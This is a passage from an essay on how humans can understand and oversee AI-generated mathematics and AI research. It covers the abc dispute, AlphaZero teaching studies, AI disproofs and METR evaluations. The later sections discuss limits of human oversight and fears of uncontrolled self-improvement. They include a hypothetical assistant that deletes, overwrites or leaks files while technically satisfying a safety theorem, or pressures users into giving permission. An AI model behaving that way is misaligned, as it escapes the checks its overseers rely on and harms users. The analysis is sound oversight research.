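Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that the LANA team found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had reported one, and that the journal's referees had failed. A reader, Wolfgang Keller, objected that the team's report describes a different problem from the one Scholze and Stix raised. Woit replied that Mochizuki still has no convincing argument for the step, but acknowledged that this was a non-expert's opinion. The LANA team's position is that the published papers don't contain a proof that outsiders can follow, but that Scholze and Stix have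 not shown that the strategy must fail.

Mochizuki is running a separate formalisation with Hoshi and others. He thinks Lean is more useful for communicating his theory than for checking it, because he considers the logic simple. In April 2026 his group was early in the first of five stages. It had written skeletal code for the end of the disputed step, but Mochizuki did not consider it ready for publication. Skeletal code can show that a conclusion follows from certain inputs, but it cannot settle the dispute if one of those inputs is the disputed claim.

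### What Lean could settle

A formal proof of the classification would show whether any case was still missing. Lean programmers write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean reports every theorem that depends on one, so a 1,200-page gap could not go unnoticed. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem would be harder than for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement must define every family of groups and all 26 sporadic groups. If it defined a family too broadly, Lean might accept a theorem that allowed groups nobody had found. Even a formal proof of the correct statement would not teach students how to use the methods on other problems.

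The abc conjecture is much easier to state, so a complete Lean proof by Mochizuki's method would quickly establish that the conjecture is true. A failed attempt would be much less conclusive, because translators can get stuck on a false step or on a correct one they have misunderstood. LANA has still made progress by reducing a dispute about who understands the theory to a question about condition (9-1). Mathematicians can try to prove or disprove that condition, although Mochizuki would also have to agree that it is the one his proof needs.

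Somebody might also prove the abc conjecture another way. On 7 December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and an unnamed colleague had proved it and several other major conjectures, with heavy use of Claude. Two days later, Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres* that all 41 published files lacked proofs. Hunt (2026) explains in *Levent Alpöge* that the files contain formal statements followed by "sorry". If the proofs appear and Lean accepts them, mathematicians will know that abc is true without knowing whether Corollary 3.12 is.

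The announcement is also relevant to theory-building, because it describes the main task as finding "the right definition". If Claude found that definition, that could be better evidence of theory-building than anything in the October release. Mathematicians will need to see the proofs to judge how much the definition contributes.

### Asking the author, and asking a machine

Mochizuki's critics could question him in person, and the LANA team had Hoshi's help for more than a year. Neither group was convinced, but the discussions narrowed the dispute to a single step. With the classification, asking the authors was often the quickest way to find out what a paper had left out, and that becomes impossible as they die.

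A company can keep an AI model available indefinitely, and thousands of readers can question it at once. Its answers may still be poor, as Moshkovitz found when Astra gave her a confused account of part of the Unique Games proof. A formal proof makes such answers safer to use, because a reader can ask the model to turn its explanation into Lean and check whether the steps are valid.

AI could also make rewriting proofs faster. Sernau and colleagues took five days to rewrite the Riemann proof with Claude, while the second-generation proof of the classification has taken more than 40 years. However, a model rewriting the classification could learn only from the written record, so it would have to rediscover anything the experts passed on only in conversation.

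Both theories are famous partly because they were so hard to check, so they make unfamiliar mathematics look harder to absorb than it usually is. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, also used new methods, and specialists had accepted it by 2006. A machine-made field would start without a community like the one that shared the ideas of group theory. But if its theorems came with formal proofs, readers would escape Mochizuki's vicious circle, because they would know the results were true before spending years on the concepts.

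## How far people have caught up with machine discoveries

AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, so any ideas in its play that human players lack came from its own training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Their study is the best controlled evidence on whether people can learn what a machine has discovered on its own. The mathematical cases from 2026 are less controlled, but they show how long the learning took.

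### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's neural network converts a chess position into thousands of numbers before it suggests a move, and a search program then explores the likely continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for candidate concepts, each a weighted combination of the network's numbers that was at least as high in the preferred line as in the rejected ones at every step. They also kept the weights as small as possible, which pushes most of them to zero.

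To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that found the right move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on these positions had to help more than training on random ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
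- **Novelty:** They compared the network's response to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its response to 17,184 from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

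| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move puts White's bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to that square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not this combination. The player who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

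*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a lesson that failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. The player rejected the right pawn advance because Black could reply by holding on to extra material, but AlphaZero gave that material less weight than space.

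The results are encouraging but weak. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. If the 13 concepts are the sample, any whole-number changes that fit those counts and that average give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the published figure suggests. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think players this strong look for them anyway.

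The filters also favoured concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The lessons didn't give anyone AlphaZero's ability to calculate, but people can learn ideas from a machine even if they remain permanently worse than it at chess.

### Unit distances and the next conjecture

Paul Erdős's best answer to the unit distance problem was to place the n points in a square grid, which puts many pairs exactly one unit apart. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edges has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 0<sup>2</sup> + 5<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances. A squared distance of 325 gives 24 such points. Larger grids allow better choices, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that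 if the greatest possible number of unit-distance pairs is written as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

OpenAI's model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The proof, as simplified by nine mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1.
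2. Replace these with a richer number system, in which each number corresponds to a point in many planes at once.
3. Find a large supply of steps that have length exactly 1 in every one of those planes.
4. Take a block of points in this system and keep only their positions in one plane. Every such step between two points still has length 1.

The number of available steps grows exponentially with the number of planes. The new idea was to let the number of planes increase without limit. The points must not become too spread out as planes are added, and number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build systems that prevent this.

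Alon and colleagues fitted the complete proof into about five pages. The model's proof controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that one was enough. One version of the simplified argument gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. OpenAI reported that Sawin had raised the exponent to 1.014 with another refinement. With 10<sup>100</sup> points, an extra 0.014 in the exponent multiplies the number of pairs by about 25.

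The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, about a week after the announcement, people used the technique to disprove another major conjecture, the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture was that a large set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. More precisely, for a set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must grow almost as fast as n<sup>2</sup>. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members, counting a number added to itself, but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, have 19 products but 55 sums.

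Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built a counterexample by multiplying the members of a set with few sums by those of a set with few products. They too used number systems of ever higher degree. They left open whether the conjecture holds for whole numbers. Bloom had already thought about the problem a good deal. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that knowing something might be possible makes one "willing to try a bit harder".

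They had more than a week to absorb the technique. Bloom and Sawin were both among the nine mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had privately asked Sawin and others to verify the proof. OpenAI staff had also made the proof easier to read, using Codex, the company's coding assistant, to improve the model's exposition before anyone outside the company saw it.

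Others soon built on the sum-product construction. In June, *Power-Saving Bounds For Monic Minkowski Polynomials* (2026) adapted it to a problem about polynomials. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that constructions of this kind cannot give a counterexample inside any one fixed number system, so the approach needs number systems of growing degree. Readers of these later papers can learn the method from Bloom and colleagues without reading the AI's proof.

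### Simpler proofs about computation

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking every group of three takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps, but sorting the list first reduces this to about n<sup>2</sup>. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for shortest paths, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems have no faster methods either.

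An internal Anthropic model found a way to lower both exponents. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who specialise in this area, then simplified and strengthened its proof, giving other researchers a version that two experts had already worked through. Their paper of 5 October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…*, reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first change would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring the method's overhead. The theoretical effect is much larger, because the assumptions ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponents.

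Three weeks later, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. Better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the hypothesis held that no method could get it below some fixed number above 1. The refutation gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were, for illustration, the square root of n, the count for 100 variables would fall from 2<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>30</sup>, to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

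Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. It is unclear how much they relied on AI. Anthropic reported in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had also found such an algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, and without human input.

### A proof its reader chose to replace

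In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a less happy experience with a much smaller result. The writer had posed two open problems in 2015 and had tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on both without success. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, asked the same model to try to prove that the first problem was NP-hard, and it produced a proof on its first attempt, after nearly an hour.

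The AI's proof was a little over seven pages long. Although it was in the author's own research area, the author struggled to see the intuition behind it or remember all its notation at once. The author questioned the AI repeatedly and found no mistakes, but it seemed easier to prove the theorem again from scratch. The new proof took two pages and gave a slightly stronger result. The AI's answer had shown which way the problem would turn out, and ChatGPT helped check the new proof.

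This is evidence both for and against the claim that people fall behind. The author found a better proof than the machine's, but doing so took long enough to delay other work, and an AI could presumably tackle several variants of the original problem just as quickly. The author doubts that everyone who generates such proofs will take the same care with them.

The author already knew the subject, and a two-page proof existed, so the difficulty had little to do with layers. The AI seems to have kept going with a complicated argument where most people would have looked for a simpler one. Better training in exposition might fix this.

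### How deep were the results?

The table compares these cases with the Unique Games proof, which contained an unfamiliar new code.

| Machine result | What people did | How long it took | AI help with the human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers | About a week after the announcement | AI had helped to edit the original proof |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Simplified and strengthened the proof | They finished before publication | Unclear |
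| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Found simpler proofs | Days | Unclear |
| The blogger's open problem | Found a shorter proof of a stronger result | "Quite a while" | AI gave the answer and checked the new proof |
| Unique Games | Explained the main idea in a talk, without the soundness analysis | Five weeks | Astra answered questions, and Claude rewrote the proof |

People worked fastest when a proof was close to what they already knew. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier papers, and a number theorist had only one substantial new idea to learn. Bloom says that to find the proof first, a person would have needed enough interest to spend a long time on the problem, willingness to try to disprove what Erdős believed, confidence that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowledge of the right theory. Few people had all four, though each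 is common enough among mathematicians.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. If the shortest useful set of hints takes k bits and the expert then works for a time t, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t. The first term is the number of possible sets an expert without hints could try, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a billion for 30.

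For unit distances, the first hint could be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit of information but would have surprised most people. The next could be to generalise Erdős's grid. After that, Sawin thought it would help to suggest a sequence of number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short. He suspects that it would be much shorter than the set for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related Erdős problem, which asks how many different distances a set of points must have. That proof introduced several unexpected ideas.

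Another system's work supports this view. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The researchers ran the system after OpenAI's announcement, when they already knew that a counterexample existed.

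A short set of hints also makes a proof quicker to learn, because an expert who is told the three ideas will find most of the rest familiar. These cases show that specialists can quickly absorb one layer of machine-made mathematics when it builds on mathematics they know. They don't show what would happen if machines added ten layers before anyone began to read.

The speed also depended on a lot of expert attention. In May, nine mathematicians, several of them among the best known in the world, wrote about a single proof. If nine mathematicians wrote about each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, that would take 3,348 written contributions.

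### What would count as keeping up?

If keeping up means proving important theorems before machines do, people have already fallen behind on many famous problems. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls this view of progress the "checklist model", in which mathematics advances by settling a list of major problems that people have drawn up. In her alternative, the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended and its direction depends partly on human purposes and experience.

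*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes Daniel Litt's thought experiment about a total loss of priority. Superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof, so a mathematician can read any of the books but can never write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and start work at once. He says his own job would not change, because it is already to try to understand things.

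By that standard, people keep up as long as they go on learning, however far ahead the machines are. This is compatible with Borretti's prediction that the frontier will move more than a lifetime away, since a mathematician could keep learning for an entire career and never reach the newest results. Litt's answer also depends on what a mathematician enjoys. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, imagines a librarian who completes each of an author's unfinished stories in a million variations. He says the author might well keep writing, but asks why anyone would want to put the author through that.

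Bessis opens his essay by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". On this view, the unit distance result was complete only when people could explain it and use it elsewhere. Bloom asks whether the result improved anyone's understanding of geometry and answers with a "moderated yes". It showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected, but it didn't supply the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

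Bessis also recalls that his best theorem occurred to him just before his last invited conference talk, so he added it as a remark on the final slide. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive, because people get little credit for proving a theorem that already belongs to someone else. AI could remove the same incentive on a much larger scale by announcing thousands of results that somebody still needs to explain.

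Tao's standard applies to the mathematical community as a whole. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) summarises a public lecture Tao gave at Caltech three days after OpenAI's October release. He thinks people have overemphasised using AI to solve open problems. He hopes AI will help sustain the community of mathematicians, whose understanding would continue to guide how people apply mathematics. According to The Decoder, he also expects people to keep deciding which results matter. By this standard, the community keeps up as long as someone understands each important result and can teach it to others, even if individual members fall behind.

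The unit distance technique meets much of that standard. People have simplified it, explained why it works, applied it to another problem and worked out some of its limits.

### Who would pay for the understanding?

Borretti replies that AI will also explain mathematics better than people can, and that nobody will pay for human understanding once machines can use the results without it.

Rubinstein wrote his guide to the Riemann proof with AI models, which is a promising sign that they can help explain mathematics, but the blogger's seven-page proof shows that the models are still uneven. If their explanations improve, they could reduce the backlog even when no human expert has time to write about a result.

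The argument about money is stronger for engineering than for pure mathematics. A firm that can use a faster algorithm may have no reason to pay anyone to study its proof. But the mathematicians who worked through the unit distance proof mostly didn't depend on firms. In their acknowledgements, they thank government research agencies in the United States, Canada and Taiwan, the Royal Society and several charitable foundations. These funders have long paid for mathematics with no immediate commercial use. They could decide that explanations from AI are enough, but competition between firms doesn't force them to.

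They might still fund too few people. The blogger suspects that keeping up with AI would take more mathematicians than there are now, and thinks universities are unlikely to grow fast enough.

Training may be a greater problem than money. The blogger could find a two-page proof only after years of proving related results, and wonders whether they would have put in those years if they could have pressed a button and had the answer in an hour. The experts who digested the unit distance proof had also learned their subjects before AI could do research. Gowers worries that fewer people will now spend years building that expertise. According to The Decoder, he fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community truly understands it. People would then have fallen behind even if every result were shallow enough for a trained mathematician to learn.

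## Could people still judge AI research they cannot follow?

The worry about oversight begins with pure mathematics and ends with the design of AI systems. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. AI systems produce mathematics that no person understands.
2. New AI systems come to depend on that mathematics.
3. To judge an AI system, a person has to understand the mathematics it depends on.
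4. Proof checkers, experiments and other AI systems cannot make up for a lack of understanding.

If all four are true, a company that wants to know whether a new design is safe has to trust the AI that produced it. So far, people have managed to explain important machine-made proofs within days or weeks. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI research will ever need mathematics that people cannot follow, and whether people would have to understand it to judge the results.

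### Two forecasts from November 2026

Two days after Alpöge released his proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him calling the proof the work of a person helped by "an alien mind that we don't understand". Wang expected models to automate all of AI research and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. Kanchwala reports in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang also considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and thinks AI could speed up progress in nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor.

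Wang compares the difficulty of AI research with that of the Riemann hypothesis, but the two also differ in how easily anyone can judge the results. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, so several proof-checking kernels could confirm a proof before anybody understood it. "This model is safe to release" can't be checked that way because it has no exact statement. An AI might therefore find AI research easier than the Riemann hypothesis and still leave people less certain about the results.

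Wang thinks the remaining obstacles are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. Experiments take time, and people can observe them. When critics accused the AI companies of handing over control, he answered that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model by months. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to spend most of their computing on customers instead of self-improvement. Such limits would give reviewers more time, but a laboratory that adopted them alone could fall behind its competitors, the pressure Borretti describes.

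The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar forecast by different reasoning in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI research, since models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but were solving famous open problems three years later.

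Patel accepts that AI has done best where a computer can check the answer, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields. But Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models more capable, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew about attention, its central ingredient. On this account, progress often comes from combining known ideas and trying the result.

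If Patel is right, AI research can speed up without depending on new mathematics, which weakens the argument's second premise. A recipe found by trial and error may be short enough for an engineer to read even if nobody can explain why it works, as is already the case with much of deep learning.

Reviewers could still have too much to read, even if every change were simple. Suppose AI raises the number of changes a laboratory makes to its training methods from 20 a week to 2,000, and each change takes a reviewer one day to check. The laboratory would need 400 reviewers instead of four. Laboratories are already delegating much of their research work to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

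Mathematics matters more when somebody wants a guarantee. Trial and error can show that a training method usually works, but a theorem might prove that a certain kind of failure will almost never happen.

### A training method with a safety theorem

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that manages customers' files, and wants it to ask for permission before deleting anything. An AI proposes a new training method that costs a tenth as much as the current one. It also supplies a proof that an assistant trained this way will keep asking for permission, but the proof uses 20 layers of mathematics that no person has learned.

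The theorem itself is short. If customers' requests follow the same pattern as those in the training data, and the computer's arithmetic is exact, then the assistant deletes a file without permission on at most one request in a million. A reviewer would want to ask four questions before accepting this guarantee.

1. **Does the proof hold?** Lean can answer this, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.
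2. **Is the formal property the one the company wants?** The formal statement might count only uses of the computer's delete command. An assistant that overwrote a file with blanks would destroy it without breaking the rule. "Permission" is harder still to define, because a customer who clicks "yes" to "Tidy up this folder?" may not realise that files will disappear.
3. **Do the assumptions fit the real system?** Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are of a kind that never appeared in training. The theorem allows about one failure a day among the familiar requests and sets no limit on failures among the other 1,000. Real chips also round their arithmetic, so somebody has to find out whether the rounding matters.
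4. **What did the theorem leave out?** It covers only deletion. An assistant could satisfy it while emailing private files to strangers, or while pestering customers until they gave permission.

Lean checks only the proof. A reviewer could find every other flaw in this example without learning any of the 20 layers, because the theorem's statement uses ordinary ideas such as files, requests and permission. Layers inside a proof do little harm to oversight when a kernel can check them, but unfamiliar concepts in the statement make oversight difficult.

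Suppose the theorem also assumes that the assistant's network is "K-regular", a property whose definition takes 15 layers to learn. A reviewer who hasn't learned them cannot tell what the assumption means, let alone whether it is true. The company may still be able to check it, if the AI can write a program that tests for K-regularity and prove in Lean that the program is correct. The company can then run the program on its network, and the theorem can be restated without the unfamiliar term, as a claim that if this program outputs "yes", the assistant will rarely delete files without permission.

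A company could therefore insist that the final statement of any safety theorem use only concepts its reviewers understand, however strange the proof. The Riemann proof would pass because its 17 million lines of code ended in a short statement in familiar terms. But some useful guarantees may be impossible to state in familiar terms, and no program can test an assumption about what customers or attackers will do next year. Some of the properties that matter most, such as honesty, also have no exact definition in either old or new concepts.

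Reviewers who know that a theorem is true but not why also have no idea what happens just outside its assumptions. Understanding why would help, just as an engineer who understands why a bridge stands has some idea of what would make it fall. For example, a theorem might guarantee that a system's failure rate is below one in a million when certain assumptions hold. If they don't quite hold, the rate might rise to two in a million or to one in two, and the reviewers couldn't tell which from the theorem alone.

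### Sahai's fusion plant

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the same point about the physical world in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He imagines that an AI proposes a fusion power plant based on a principle no human had conceived of. The plant would produce one terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, and robots are ready to build it.

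The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but, as Sahai writes, "a theorem can only exist within a model". The theorem would be about equations that are supposed to describe the plant. Before approving construction, people would need evidence that the equations describe matter under the conditions inside the plant, and that the materials behave as the model assumes. They would also want to know where the stored energy goes when the plant shuts down. Experience with older plants would help little because the design is so new.

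Sahai wants communities of people to understand why the design works and why they should be confident in it. He doesn't want people to repeat calculations that an AI can do more reliably, and he acknowledges that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision. He takes seriously the reply that AI should judge the design too and decide whether to build the plant. But he objects that enormously consequential decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. His objection is partly about who ought to decide, so better AI would not fully answer it.

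He proposes training and employing many more mathematicians. Research groups would spend a term or a year on one set of ideas from an AI, with help from AI systems. The groups would form a "deployable intellectual reserve" that society could call on when a discovery mattered.

More groups could cover more results by dividing them up, but that wouldn't help when each result builds on the one before. If the power plant depended on 20 layers of new mathematics, a group that wanted to understand all of it would still have to learn the layers in order.

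Twenty groups could partly avoid this by each studying one layer and taking the theorems of the layer below as given. Lean would check that the proofs fit together, but each group would still need to learn the definitions it inherited. A false assumption about the real plant could also go unnoticed if it affected several layers and each group thought another was responsible for it.

Training also takes time. A student who starts university in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2035, several years after Patel expects AI to have matched the best experts in every field. So for the first few years, the reserve would have to come from people who are already trained. Sahai does ask mathematicians to work on problems far beyond their usual interests.

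He considers the objection that AI will make each person so much more effective that the world needs fewer mathematicians. He replies that people have biological limits and that understanding something deeply takes time. That is true, but the number of people needed also depends on how many more results AI explanations let each group study and how many more results machines produce, and nobody has measured either. If each group could study ten times as many results and machines produced five times as many, the number of groups could fall by half. If machines produced 50 times as many, it would have to grow fivefold.

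### Is checking easier than finding?

Many people respond to the worry about oversight by saying that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer may take years to find the factors of a large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. Someone given a solution to a 3SAT problem can likewise check each condition in turn. If AI research were like this, people could judge discoveries they would never have made.

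People could still judge some AI research they cannot follow. If an AI claims that a prompt makes a model reveal private data, a tester can enter the prompt and see what happens. A claim that no such prompt exists is much harder to check, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>200</sup> possible strings of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but even a billion tests would cover a negligible share of the sensible ones.

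One example is enough to confirm that something exists, but a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists needs a proof or some other reason to believe that nobody has overlooked anything. Claims about safety are mostly of the second kind. The reply therefore works best for reports of danger and worst for promises of safety, unless the promise comes with a formal proof, and even then questions remain about what the proof states and assumes.

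### Judging a method by its results

People also judge many things by experiment without understanding them. Doctors could see that aspirin reduced pain and fever, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. A reviewer might similarly test a new training method by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the two.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experimenters did not need to know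 what happened inside either model, because the task had a clear score.

This was a pilot on a single task, so it gives little idea of how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research in general. But it supports the reply that results can replace understanding, at least when everyone agrees on what to measure and the answer comes quickly.

Rare failures are a greater problem. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the file assistant fails on fewer than one request in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to requests like those in the tests. A company might want a limit far below one in a million for a failure that could cause a disaster the first time it happened.

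#### Research ability is getting harder to measure

Experiments also require somebody to design a good test, which is becoming harder. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

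METR normally measures how long a task takes a skilled person by having skilled people do it. If the horizon kept doubling at this rate, it would reach about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 2,700 hours after two, well over a year of full-time work. By the time someone had finished a task that long, the model it was meant to test would be several generations old. METR could use estimates instead, but the measure would then depend on how well people judge the length of work that nobody has done.

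Models can also outgrow a test before anyone replaces it. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set. This made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and so to tell whether a recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Other people have examined the figures and found some more reliable than others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks.

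- The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent.
- If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

One possible error could affect the doubling time too. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would appear shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

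Equal steps on the scale also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who looked only at the doublings could mistake quick progress through the easy range for a sudden gain in ability.

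Work inside companies differs even more from benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's measure, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. The comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, so the exact ratios matter less than the fact that the gap is large.

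Kinniment and colleagues also included some tasks with no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design a new test of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble the work of a reviewer, so people still seem to be better at judging research than the systems that increasingly carry it out. But METR had to rely on its staff's opinions to find this out, which is slower and less exact than running a program.

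#### A review from inside Anthropic

METR has also tried to judge AI research from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A year's worth of earlier progress would then take between four and about nine months. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

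METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

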